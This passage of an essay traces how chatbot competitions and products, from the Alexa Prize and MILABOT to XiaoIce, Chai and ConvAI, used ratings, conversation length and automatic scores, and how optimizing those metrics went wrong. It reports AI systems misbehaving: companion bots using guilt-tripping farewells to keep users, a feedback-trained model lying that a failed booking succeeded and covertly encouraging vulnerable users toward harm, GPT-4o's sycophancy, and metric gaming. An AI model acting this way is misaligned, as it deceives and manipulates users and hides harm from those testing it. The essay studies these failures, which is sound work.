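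Khatri and colleagues recommend steering conversations toward what the user likes instead of what the bot does well, and cite a small trial by the Iris team. Returning users gave an average of 4.02 stars with personalized topic suggestions and 2.80 without them, but new users gave 3.22 with them and 3.65 without. Because the great majority of users were new, the overall average was lower with the suggestions, at 3.33 against 3.46. A team that relied on the overall average could have dropped a feature that its returning users seemed to like.

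The bot Alana chose each reply from the suggestions of several modules, including a version of ELIZA. When its team switched off modules one at a time and compared the ratings, removing ELIZA made the biggest difference. No Loebner entrant had been able to run such a test. From 2018, Amazon gave the teams a toolkit for testing two versions of a bot on different customers and comparing the star ratings, and by 2021 all nine teams were running such experiments on some of their customers.

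The bots also asked many questions. Gabriel, Liu and colleagues write in *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize* that many teams ended replies with a question to keep the conversation going. Chirpy Cardinal asked one on every turn. Software that Amazon gave the teams in 2018 may have encouraged this. It scored each reply partly on whether there was a natural way to continue, and Amazon's definition of that criterion used a reply that asks the user a question as its example.

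Some bots talked as if they had human lives. Gabriel and colleagues write that well-defined personas made conversations with Tartan, Bernard and Emora (the 2020 winner) more consistent and interesting, and that a sense of persona is important to success. *Let's Chat* (Soper, Pacquetet and colleagues, 2022) quotes a 2021 finalist that said it had eaten some amazing chicken salad tea sandwiches that day. The user replied, "How can you eat something? You're a computer."

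A bot that shares an experience, such as eating a sandwich, gives the user something to respond to, and people tend to answer a personal remark with one of their own, which would help both the ratings and the duration. A program whose replies come from human conversations is also likely to produce such remarks, because people talk about what they eat. The remarks can't be an attempt to fool a judge, since nobody had asked the bots to pass as human.

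By the end of the first year, Ram and colleagues had noticed that work on user experience took the least effort and brought the largest gains. Teams that focused mainly on science and neglected user experience were not among the top performers.

### What users wanted

Soper and colleagues studied 8,650 conversations from 2021 and found that users also changed the subject abruptly, in 4 percent of their turns. When asked about a favorite ice cream flavor, one user said, "Let's talk about aliens." The median user turn was three words long, and the median bot turn was 21. In 39 percent of conversations, the user addressed the bot as "Alexa" at least once, often to get its attention when it had misunderstood.

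Some of the bots' odd behavior therefore suited their audience. When a user gives three-word answers, the bot has to supply the material, and the user can leave at any moment if it runs out of things to say. Soper and colleagues conclude that socialbots should not copy human conversation too closely, because users expect something different from them. About two-thirds of users' questions and requests were social, such as asking for an opinion, but the practical ones were associated with higher ratings.

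The Stanford team found that 53 percent of the replies written by Chirpy Cardinal's neural network contained an error, such as repetition or a question about something the user had already said. The team also could not make sense of 22 percent of what users said, because of background noise and speech recognition mistakes. Errors and complaints were only loosely connected. Some users ignored obvious mistakes, while others objected to personal questions that most users didn't mind.

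Users complained about the constant questions too, saying "you ask too many questions" or "that's not what I wanted to talk about". The Stanford team tried replacing questions with statements and found that people took the lead more often. Statements of opinion, such as that the bot liked a certain TV show, worked better than claims that it had watched the show the day before. Short signals of attention like "I see" worked best when the bot used them about a third of the time. The team reports that users who took the lead had longer and more informative conversations, so asking a question on every turn may not have been the best way to keep people talking.

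### Whether ratings and durations rose together

Sounding Board won the 2017 finals with an average rating of 3.17 stars and an average conversation of 10 minutes 22 seconds. Alquist, from the Czech Technical University, won in 2021 with 3.28 stars and 14 minutes 14 seconds, according to Amazon Science's *Alexa Prize faculty advisors provide insights on the competition*. The winning conversations were 37 percent longer than in 2017, but the rating was only 0.11 stars higher.

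The table compares these results with the highest weekly average rating and a 90th-percentile duration from ordinary customers shortly before the finals in three later years.

| Year | Who was talking to the bots | Rating | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Finals, Sounding Board | 3.17 | 10 min 22 s |
| 2021 | Finals, Alquist | 3.28 | 14 min 14 s |
| 2020 | Customers, best figures | 3.71 | 14 min 19 s |
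| 2021 | Customers, best figures | 3.56 | 12 min 7 s |
| 2023 | Customers, best figures | 3.50 | 9 min 8 s |

Customer ratings and conversation durations rose together until 2020, then both fell. Between the 2018 and 2020 semifinals, the average rating across all teams rose from 3.19 to 3.47, and the finalists' 90th-percentile duration rose from about 10 minutes to just over 12. This is what one would expect if people talk longer with a bot they like. Duration grew much faster than ratings only in the finals, and that comparison is weak evidence because it rests on two winners judged by different people.

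Christopher Manning, faculty adviser to Stanford's team, Chirpy Cardinal, told Amazon Science that the team's conversations in the 2021 finals were on average more than twice as long as the year before, which he called "a sign of success!" The longer conversations did not move the team up from second place, but the other teams may have improved as well.

Ratings from different years are also hard to compare. In 2021 Amazon sent some customers to the 2020 winner, and its rating was 9.7 percent lower than at the end of the previous year's semifinals. Hu and colleagues think users had come to expect more, though they also note that nobody had updated the bot's knowledge. That drop is larger than most of the differences in the table. The later bots may have been better than their ratings suggest.

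### Offensive replies and offensive users

An average star rating does little to guard against rare but serious failures. If one customer in ten thousand hears something appalling and gives one star instead of five, the bot's average drops by 0.0004. Amazon therefore also used software to monitor what the bots said and switch off any that gave profane or offensive replies. A bot that was switched off could not return for at least six hours. Ram and colleagues say such incidents remained infrequent in 2017.

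The risk came partly from where teams found their material. Alana, for example, drew on popular Reddit forums. Khatri and colleagues note that most teams relied on Reddit and Twitter, which contained a lot of offensive text. Both sites were also good sources of the surprising remarks that people enjoyed. Amazon's first filters were lists of forbidden words. The company also tested classifiers trained on labeled examples, but the one that did best on insults caught only 40 percent of them.

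Many of the problematic responses contained no forbidden words. Ostendorf describes a user who asked to talk about Santa Claus, only for the bot to call Santa "the most elaborate lie ever told". The joke is harmless for an adult, but a child might have been listening. When another user accepted the bot's offer to share something about Goldilocks, it observed that Mama Bear and Papa Bear slept in separate beds and that Baby Bear was probably the only thing keeping the family together.

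The Santa Claus line also appears among the test sentences for the filter that Amazon built in 2018. The organizers started with a list of about 800 offensive words, used it to find internet forums where such language was common, and collected 20 million comments, half of them offensive, to train a classifier. The classifier was 96 percent accurate on remarks from the Alexa Prize, compared with 81 percent for the word list. Of the five filters that Khatri and colleagues compared, it was the only one that caught the Santa Claus line.

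Users were also offensive. The Stanford team estimates that users swore or used openly offensive language in more than 10 percent of Chirpy Cardinal's conversations. The team tried different replies and counted how often the user offended again. Politely declining and then changing the subject worked best ("I'd rather not talk about that. So, who's your favorite musician?"). Replies that changed the subject reduced repeat offenses by as much as 53 percent compared with those that did not. Adding the user's name helped a little more. Asking users why they had said it made them slightly more likely to offend again, and rebuking them made no significant difference.

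Deflection was the right answer here, and the team had measured its effect on something other than star ratings. The researchers still worried that, because most voice assistants have a female voice by default, one that responds to abuse by pleasantly changing the subject could reinforce stereotypes about how women should respond to it. They cite work by, among others, Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser of the Alana team.

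### A separate prize for science

By 2021 the ratings conflicted with the research Amazon wanted from the competition. That year's bots began with much higher ratings than their predecessors but finished the semifinals with lower ones. Hu and colleagues attributed much of the decline to the teams' experiments. Emora's team had moved to a system that converted what users said into logical statements and drew inferences from them. The system could respond very specifically to remarks its rules covered, but the rules covered too few. Alquist's team relied less on the scripted conversations that had served it well and more on a neural network. Alquist still won the finals, so experimenting did not rule out success.

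For the 2023 competition, Amazon added a Scientific Invention and Innovation Prize. *Advancing Open Domain Dialog* (Johnston, Flagg and colleagues, 2023) describes it as judging the technology behind the systems. Teams submitted short papers on their innovations, and six teams presented their work to a panel of Amazon judges, who chose three winners. The original prize still went to the team with the highest ratings in the finals.

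That year, for the first time, bots that relied on large language models were competitive without handwritten conversations. But ratings were lower than in 2021, which Johnston and colleagues link to higher expectations now that the public had used such models. The bots still often tried to change the subject before the user was ready. Their builders no longer needed frequent topic changes to hide a shortage of material, so either the habit had remained after the original reason for it was gone or the bots were still bad at detecting when someone had lost interest.

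Amazon also tried to reduce the noise in the ratings by comparing bots in pairs. For each pair, it looked only at customers who had rated both bots and counted how many preferred each one. The results were close to pairwise votes, so it no longer mattered that some people rated more generously than others.

The teams still competed for the old prize after the new one was introduced. Johnston and colleagues report that during the semifinals, work on language models and on pictures for devices with screens took the teams' attention away from "chasing user satisfaction". In the last two weeks, with places in the finals at stake, the teams returned their attention to user satisfaction.

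## Chatbots trained on ratings and conversation length, 2017 to 2026

Most Alexa Prize teams used customers' ratings to decide which of their own ideas to keep. A few trained software directly on the ratings, so a bot could learn a trick that a designer who shared Whalen's objection to non sequiturs would have refused to use.

The most fully documented early case is MILABOT, the University of Montreal's entry in the 2017 Alexa Prize. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes the system component by component.

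### How MILABOT picked a reply

MILABOT contained 22 programs that produced replies. One used templates from Wallace's ALICE, and another was a version of ELIZA. Others found comments on Reddit or in The Washington Post, searched the web, or stated one of about 2,500 facts. One program had 40 opening questions, such as whether the user had pets. Another had 35 stock remarks, including "I don't know", to keep a conversation going when nothing else fitted. When a user mentioned having two rabbits, the candidate replies included "Hurrah! Two is a good number of rabbits", the fact that male rabbits are called bucks, and "bye doggie".

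Some messages, such as a question about the bot's name, triggered a fixed answer. For the rest, a neural network scored each candidate reply using 1,458 features of the reply and the conversation so far, and the bot gave the highest-scoring one.

To train the network, the team paid crowdworkers for almost 200,000 labels that graded replies from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (excellent). The workers saw only the last few lines of a conversation, and they often gave high grades to generic replies, which are acceptable once but tiresome when repeated. ELIZA's method therefore did well under this scoring rule too. The team corrected for this by hand, lowering every 5 to a 4 for four of the programs, including the ALICE and ELIZA ones, and taking a point off any reply made up only of very common words.

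Starting from this network, the team trained several policies, or rules for choosing among the candidates. The original network and two of the new policies, both trained with reinforcement learning, did best in preliminary tests. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its choices to earn more of a numerical reward.

The policy called REINFORCE learned from a few thousand conversations that customers had rated. It divided each conversation's stars equally among the turns, so each reply in a four-star conversation of 20 turns earned 0.2, or nothing if the user's next message was negative. The team trained the other policy, Q-learning, in a simulation built from recorded conversations. Its reward was the network's estimate of how crowdworkers would grade each reply, and it did not use the stars. Because the simulation continued for many turns, the policy could learn that a reply with a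 lower immediate grade sometimes led to higher grades later.

REINFORCE strongly favored replies from ALICE, which were among the safest and most generic. Q-learning more often chose facts, newspaper comments and search results, which had more content but were more likely to be irrelevant. It also used the opening questions most. Training on star ratings may have led REINFORCE to choose blander replies, but the two policies also differed in training method, which could be the reason instead.

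### Three live tests

The team randomly assigned Alexa customers to different policies and compared the results. The first test covered six policies, with about 200 ratings for each, and the next two tests covered only Q-learning and REINFORCE. Conversation length counts messages from both the user and the chatbot.

| Test in 2017 | Q-learning, stars | REINFORCE, stars | Q-learning, length | REINFORCE, length |
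|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 29 to August 6 | 3.15 | 2.86 | 30.3 | 37.5 |
| August 6 to 15 | 2.92 | 3.06 | 31.8 | 34.5 |
| August 15 to 21 | 3.06 | 3.03 | 33.7 | 30.9 |

In the first test, Q-learning was rated significantly higher than the other five policies. One of the five was a simple rule, with no learning, that used Amazon's question-answering service when it had an answer and ALICE otherwise. It scored 2.86, the same as REINFORCE.

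Q-learning's lead then disappeared. With the three tests weighted by precision, the two policies are within about 0.01 stars of each other, with a margin of error of 0.13. Serban and colleagues suggest that the first test reached more children, who were on summer vacation and may have tolerated riskier replies. That may be right, but luck is a simpler explanation. The best of six noisy averages usually looks better than it is, an effect Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart.

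In the first test, REINFORCE had the longest conversations of the six policies but a lower rating than Q-learning, and its users made slightly more negative remarks. Serban and colleagues call its conversations highly engaging, but they also suspect that some users were repeating themselves in the hope of a better answer. The difference in length could have been due to chance, so the test can't show whether engagement or repetition made the conversations longer.

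Ratings did not rise steadily with length either. Customers who left after 10 to 19 messages gave lower ratings than both those who left sooner and those who stayed for 40 or more. Perhaps the customers who left first had not had time to be disappointed. Each of these groups had only 30 to 70 ratings, but the pattern held under all six policies.

Two more of the policies were trained using a model that predicted customers' ratings. The model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.19 with the actual ratings, and neither policy did better than the simple rule.

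### Length as a substitute for stars

Ratings are noisy, and they are also scarce because many customers never give one, but every conversation has a length. In *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018) asked whether length could replace ratings in training. They worked on Alana, a Heriot-Watt University bot that chose among replies from several modules.

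One version of a neural ranker was trained on user ratings and another on conversation length. Both signals describe whole conversations, so each reply was labeled with the rating or length of the conversation it came from. The length version learned to distinguish replies in long conversations from replies in short ones, and the rating version learned to do the same for conversations with high and low ratings. The test paired each of about 25,000 replies that users had praised, with remarks like "that's pretty cool", with a reply picked at random. The ranker had to score the praised reply higher.

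The rating version was right 84.7 percent of the time and the length version 82.4 percent when each was trained on 500,000 examples. Only about half of the team's conversations had ratings, so there was more data for training on length. With up to a million examples, the length version reached 87 percent. A ranker with hand-set weights was right 47.8 percent of the time, slightly less often than random guessing would be.

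This comparison shows that conversation length contains useful information about which replies people like. It used recorded conversations, so it did not test whether a bot trained on length would be pleasant to talk to. The wrong answers were also random, so a ranker could do well by recognizing replies that were on topic.

Shalyminov and colleagues also removed the longest 5 percent of conversations before training, since some were long only because users kept repeating themselves. They removed quizzes too. These precautions were sensible, but they took out the clearest cases in which length was misleading. If a bot kept training on its own live conversations, someone would have to keep finding and removing such cases.

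One of their arguments for length is that it correlated more strongly than ratings did with the number of turns in which users gave positive feedback (0.67 versus 0.11). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a longer conversation has more turns for both praise and complaints. Length also had a correlation of 0.49 with negative feedback.

### What the two signals measure

In Alana's data, the correlation between ratings and conversation length was 0.11. Walker, Harmon and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE*, found almost the same correlation, 0.134, for Athena, a socialbot from the University of California, Santa Cruz. Length therefore accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in Athena's ratings (0.134² ≈ 0.018). Both correlations are for single conversations. The much stronger link in Amazon's data was between each bot's average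 rating and average conversation length, and averaging mostly cancels out differences between users.

PARADISE is a method that uses features software can measure to predict how well a conversation went. Walker and colleagues applied it to about 32,000 rated conversations, using features such as the topics discussed, the length of users' replies and how often users paid compliments. Their best model explained 13.5 percent of the variation in ratings. A model using only features available in any socialbot explained 86 percent of the variation in conversation length. They concluded that length might be the more reliable signal for training.

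That conclusion does not follow, because a quantity can be easy to predict without being a good measure of quality. The 86 percent may also be too high. Many of the features were fractions of the conversation, from which a model could sometimes infer the conversation's length. In one example, a user spent 13 of 41 exchanges on comic books, giving a value of 13/41, which hardly any conversation of another length could produce. A flexible model could use this information in ways a linear model mostly could not, and the linear model explained only 18 percent. Walker and colleagues checked for this problem by removing a few features at a time, but that would miss it if many features revealed the length.

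Nobody has predicted individual ratings very well. Ram and colleagues trained a model on 60,000 Alexa Prize conversations, and its predictions correlated at 0.35 with the real ratings. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) found no simple measure that tracked ratings better than the number of turns. It also notes that a conversation can have good and bad stretches, which a single rating cannot distinguish.

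Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, compared users' ratings with expert opinion. They used 3,608 ten-turn conversations about films between customers and Gunrock, the 2018 winner. Users had given 44 percent of the conversations five stars. An expert reviewed 50 of those five-star conversations and gave 27 of them four stars or fewer.

Experts then read about 400 pairs of conversations and chose which conversation in each pair would make them more likely to come back. They disagreed with the users' ratings in about a third of the pairs. The disagreement rate was 45 percent when the ratings were one star apart, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, and 16 percent when one conversation had five stars and the other had one.

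Liang and colleagues treat these disagreements as noise in the users' ratings. The experts did agree closely with one another, but this shows only that they shared a standard. The question was whether users wanted to return, and they are the best judges of that, even if the conversation looks dull to somebody else. Some of what Liang and colleagues call noise may have been real differences in taste.

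*Athena 2.0* (2021) describes a method of selecting topics using both ratings and conversation length. Ratings rose significantly, and conversations became about 9 percent longer.

### XiaoIce and turns per session

Microsoft adopted conversation length as the main measure of success for XiaoIce, a chatbot it launched in China in May 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) defines the measure, conversation-turns per session (CPS), as the average number of turns before a session ends. The first version averaged 5. The fourth, in August 2016, averaged 23, and the figure stayed there for two years while XiaoIce's users grew from 150 million to 660 million. Zhou and colleagues put the average for conversations between people at 9.

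They knew the measure could be gamed. A bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen a conversation because the user has to explain. They therefore averaged CPS over one to six months, because they expected that people would not keep returning to a bot that gave such replies.

Averaging over a longer period does not fully solve the problem. Suppose half of a bot's users have sessions of 5 turns and the other half 25, for an average of 15. If all the users with short sessions leave, the average rises to 25 even though the bot has lost half its users. Microsoft also counted active users, which would have revealed such a loss. It added many skills that shortened conversations, such as controlling lights and reporting the weather, so raising CPS was not its only goal.

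XiaoIce had the persona of an affectionate 18-year-old girl. Microsoft had analyzed millions of users' conversations, set aside those with swearing or bullying, and found that most of the remaining users were young women. In a sample conversation, a user asks XiaoIce whether it is human, and it answers, "Well, you'll know it after chatting with me more." A Loebner contestant might have used the same deflection to fool a judge, but here it also gave the user a reason to keep talking.

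In two other samples, the conversation continues after the user says good night. In one, XiaoIce wishes the user sweet dreams, then asks whether she knows that controlling her dreams can help her relax, and they talk for many more turns. In the other, the user is tired from waiting for a late train, and XiaoIce replies to the good night with "But I am not sleepy yet." Zhou and colleagues present these conversations as examples of humor and empathy, and the users seem to enjoy them. A bot that ended conversations when users said good night would have had a lower CPS.

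*From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) treats long sessions as proof of the bot's value to its users, and lists one that lasted more than 29 hours and 7,151 turns. Zhou and colleagues also list this session, but add that Microsoft had set a 30-minute timeout to make people take breaks for their health.

None of this is a controlled test of the measure's effect, because XiaoIce's software, users and platforms all changed between versions, and Zhou and colleagues don't compare XiaoIce with a version built for a different goal.

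### Chai's experiments on live users

Chai, an app where people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures, ran controlled tests. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built on GPT-J, an open language model. The researchers trained GPT-J further on novels because ordinary dialogue made it dull. The model wrote four possible replies to each message. A smaller model, called a reward model, estimated how engaging each reply was, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one.

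The reward model learned from what users did. In one version, a reply counted as a success if the user went on to send at least a set number of further messages. If the number was two, only the last two replies in each conversation counted as failures. In another version, a reply failed if the user pressed a button to get a different one. A third version required a reply to pass both tests.

The researchers randomly assigned new users either to one of these versions or to the same chatbot without a reward model, and followed them for thirty days. The table shows the changes relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

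| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

All three reward models made users more likely to come back. If Chai had picked the model that lengthened conversations most, it would have picked the one that improved retention least. The model that hardly lengthened conversations kept about twice as many extra users as that one, and the difference of 12.6 percentage points is about twice its margin of error.

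This is the strongest evidence so far that optimizing a score changes how people use a chatbot, because the experiment randomly assigned real users to groups that all had the same underlying language model. But Irvine and colleagues don't analyze how the replies themselves changed. Retention is also an engagement metric, and people may return to an app because it is good for them or because they find it hard to stop.

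Irvine and colleagues do not discuss how their rule for labeling replies treats farewells. When a user says goodbye and the bot says goodbye back, the bot's reply is normally the last in the conversation, so it counts as a failure. If the bot instead says something that makes the user stay for several more messages, that reply counts as a success. A reward model trained on enough conversations could therefore learn to give low scores to polite farewells, even if nobody at the company had thought about them.

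### When users say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moments when people say goodbye to chatbots. They first checked whether people do this, and found farewells in 12 to 23 percent of conversations in three datasets, more often in the longer ones.

They then tested six companion apps, including Chai, Replika and Character.ai. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with each app's chatbot, and said goodbye. The chatbots responded to 37 percent of 1,200 farewells with one of six tactics that the researchers classed as emotional manipulation. Sometimes the chatbots tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), and other times they offered something to stay for, such as a selfie.

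The audit shows that these replies are common, but not why the apps produce them. A company might have trained its chatbot on engagement or written the behavior into its instructions. A language model playing an affectionate character might also produce such replies without that training or those instructions, since people in novels and in life often ask a guest to stay. All but one of the apps sold premium features, which gave the companies a motive to encourage these replies but doesn't show how they built the chatbots.

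The effect on users is clearer, because the researchers also ran experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased participants' activity after they said goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, but staying raises the average conversation length whatever the reason.

The same tactics made participants more likely to say they would stop using the app and criticize it to others. This agrees with Chai's finding that the longest conversations did not bring the most users back. Measuring retention, rather than only session length, would give a company some reason to avoid the neediest replies.

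### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after training it on feedback from simulated users. The model was open and had already had safety training. Language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

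In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the tool and tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users wanted support for harmful plans such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training.

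The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only a small share of users responded well to harmful encouragement. Those users had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2 percent of all users, the model learned to recognize them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Simple arithmetic shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose a harmful reply gains *g* points of approval from a vulnerable user and loses *c* points from anyone else. If the model treats everybody alike, its average approval changes by

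0.02*g* − 0.98*c*,

which is positive only if *g* is more than 49 times *c*. If the model can tell the two groups apart, it never pays *c*, and any positive *g* is worth having. An average rating would look healthy in either case, and someone who tested the model while posing as an ordinary user would see nothing wrong.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the harmful behavior. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect on it, although the model did better on standard safety tests. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes left subtler manipulation in place.

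The experiment shows that feedback can produce these behaviors, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, and they describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. Their argument assumes only that a few real users sometimes approve of things that are bad for them. The booking example doesn't require even that assumption, since a sensible person will thank an assistant for a booking that seems to have gone through.

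### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had to withdraw the update and began doing so on April 28. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode.

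Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and that the changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". OpenAI could see the training data, and its diagnosis fits what Williams and colleagues had found in simulation five months earlier. The explanation is still weaker evidence than an experiment, because the update included several changes and OpenAI does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-based reward.

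OpenAI still called the new signal "often useful", since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Chai's results support the idea that disapproval is more informative than approval. Reward models trained to avoid replies with one or two stars out of four made conversations 9 to 10 percent longer, while one trained to favor four-star replies had no clear effect. Most Chai ratings were four stars, so a top rating gave little information about a reply.

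User feedback has other advantages. Williams and colleagues note that it costs the developer nothing and can help a model adapt to different people. The usual alternative is to pay raters, and MILABOT's crowdworkers had their own bias toward bland replies. A user also knows whether an answer solved the problem, which a stranger reading the transcript may have to guess.

OpenAI had some warning before the release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. It also reports that tests comparing the old and new versions on users favored the new one, and OpenAI trusted those results. Like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training, the tests relied on users' immediate reactions, so a model that had learned to please people in the moment was likely to pass them.

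## The ConvAI contests, 2017 to 2020: automatic scores against human judgement

Unlike OpenAI and Chai, which could learn from huge numbers of users, most university researchers had none. The organizers of the Conversational Intelligence Challenge, or ConvAI, wanted to give these researchers a shared task, free data and a score that anyone could compute. They ran the contest in 2017, 2018 and 2020, and changed the task and the scoring rule each time.

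In the 2017 contest, volunteers chatted with programs about a Wikipedia paragraph shown to both. A volunteer could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and afterward rated the conversation from one to five for quality, breadth and engagement. Ten programs entered and more than 1,500 volunteers took part. Dinan and colleagues report that the best program scored 2.746 for quality, compared with 3.8 for people.

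The University of Wrocław's Poetwannabe shared first place with bot#1337, whose code page, *convai-bot-1337*, lists skills such as summarizing the text and asking questions about it. In *A Talker Ensemble*, Chorowski, Łańcucki and colleagues (2018) explain that they built Poetwannabe to help users understand the article. They used a computer's memory for facts to full advantage, and accepted that the result "would be a poor contestant in the Turing test". Mauldin and Worswick had switched off useful abilities for the Loebner Prize, but a team scored on quality had no reason to do so.

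Poetwannabe still contained the old tricks. Its modules each proposed a reply with a confidence score, and one module was a version of Wallace's ALICE. In one example, the user asks which continent a storm called Cyclone Monica hit. The ALICE module proposes "That's not something I get asked all the time", with a confidence of 0.40. The module that searches Wikipedia proposes "I'd say Australia", with a confidence of 1.12, and Poetwannabe chooses that reply.

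### Assigned profiles

Many volunteers found the Wikipedia paragraphs boring, so the organizers switched to small talk for ConvAI2 in 2018. They used PersonaChat, a collection of crowdworker conversations introduced in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018). Each worker received a profile of about five short sentences written by another worker, and had to play that character while getting to know a partner. One profile includes "I like to ski", "My wife does not like me anymore" and "I like to eat cheetos". The training data had 17,878 conversations and 1,155 profiles.

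The profiles gave each program a personality to stay consistent with. Without a profile, a program that learns from thousands of people's conversations has no single personality, so it may claim to have four children in one message and none in the next. The profiles also gave the organizers a test, because a judge could look at two profiles after a conversation and say which one the program had been playing.

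The ConvAI2 profiles were fictional, like Eugene Goostman's character, but served a different purpose. Goostman's developers chose a foreign boy because judges would excuse his mistakes, and they needed the judges to believe he was real. The ConvAI2 organizers assigned the profiles, changed them for each conversation and gave the judges parts to play too. A program earned no points for passing as human. The judges may not always have known that they were talking to a program, though, since the rating question called it "this user".

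### The three automatic scores

The organizers could not pay for human judging of every entrant, so they used automatic scores to choose the finalists. They ran each team's code on 1,015 conversations that the teams had never seen. The rules in ParlAI's *ConvAI2 Competition for NIPS 2018* limited teams to one submission a month, which made it hard to tune a program to the hidden data by trial and error. Teams could choose which of the three scores to compete on.

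Perplexity measures how well a program predicts what a person actually said. For a reply of *m* words, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*m*) Σ log *p*(*wᵢ*)),

where *p*(*wᵢ*) is the probability that the program gave to the *i*-th word after seeing the words before it. Suppose a reply has four words and the program gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average the program was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

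Hits@1 is the percentage of cases in which a program picks the person's real reply from a list of twenty, so guessing would score about 5 percent. The wrong replies are chosen at random, so a program can often find the right one by looking for shared words. The organizers checked for this by adding the partner's last message to the list. Most programs' scores fell, even though repeating that message is almost never the right answer.

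F1, the word-overlap score, had a worse problem. During the contest the organizers discovered that a program could beat every entrant's F1 by always replying "i am you to do and your is like". They had made this reply by stringing together several of the most frequent words in the training data. It scored 19.6 on the hidden test, while the best entrant, from the company Hugging Face, scored 19.5.

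For example, in a sample PersonaChat conversation, one person asks whether the other watches *Game of Thrones*, and the other answers, "No, I do not have much time for TV." That answer and the fixed string each have nine words, and they share two, "I" and "do". Precision and recall are both 2/9, so F1 is also 2/9, or about 22 percent.

A program can rarely predict whether somebody will mention TV, but "I" and "you" appear often. The best way to raise F1 is therefore to output common words, whether or not they form a sentence. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this extremal Goodhart, since word overlap may indicate something about the quality of ordinary replies but not of a string like this one.

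No team entered the fixed string, but some tried to optimize the automatic scores directly. The organizers could not isolate how this affected the conversations. The string is evidence that a team could have won on F1 without building a chatbot, but not that F1 made the chatbots worse.

### Why the automatic leader lost

Hugging Face led on all three scores. *TransferTransfo* (Wolf, Sanh and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team took a large language model and trained it further on several prediction tasks at once. The resulting model had a perplexity of 16.28, far better than the next best, 29.01.

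The organizers ranked each team by its best placing on any one score and invited the top seven to the final. Lost in Conversation, which went on to win the contest, qualified by coming third on F1. It was eighth on hits@1 and had no perplexity score, so without F1, thirteen other teams would have ranked above it and it would have missed the final.

In the final round, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had short conversations with six of the programs (one team withdrew) and rated how much they enjoyed each conversation on a scale of one to four. Each program had 100 conversations. The organizers adjusted the ratings for harsh and lenient workers, but this did not change the ranking.

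| Program | Perplexity (lower is better) | Hits@1 | F1 | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | – | 17.1 | 17.77 | 3.11 |
| Hugging Face | 16.28 | 80.7 | 19.5 | 2.68 |
| Little Baby | – | 64.8 | – | 2.44 |
| Organizers' example program | – | 55.2 | 11.9 | 2.44 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 29.94 | 13.8 | 16.91 | 2.33 |
| Happy Minions | 29.01 | – | 16.01 | 1.92 |
| ADAPT Centre | 31.4 | – | 18.39 | 1.60 |
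| People | – | – | – | 3.48 |

ADAPT Centre had the second-highest F1 and the lowest enjoyment rating. The rank correlation between F1 and enjoyment was 0.2 across the five finalists with an F1 score, but five programs are too few for a firm conclusion.

The organizers wanted to know why Hugging Face had lost, so two annotators read a sample of its conversations and the winner's without knowing which was which. Both preferred the winner. A common complaint about Hugging Face's program was that it "asked too many questions". In its 100 conversations, it began a reply with a word like "what" or "where" 107 times, compared with 12 times for people. Dinan and colleagues tentatively concluded that the questions had hurt its ratings.

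The winner repeated itself more than Hugging Face's program did, so repetition doesn't explain the result. Only 86 percent of the winner's replies were unique, compared with 97 percent of Hugging Face's. The judges had little chance to notice the repetition in conversations of four to six turns, but a regular user might have tired of it.

Even the best programs were inconsistent. One said it was a professional runner and then that it was "not very athletic". Another asked what its partner did for a living after the partner had mentioned working on computers, and the partner replied, "I just told you silly". Hits@1 can't detect such mistakes because it tests each reply against the earlier part of a conversation between two people, which includes nothing the program itself said.

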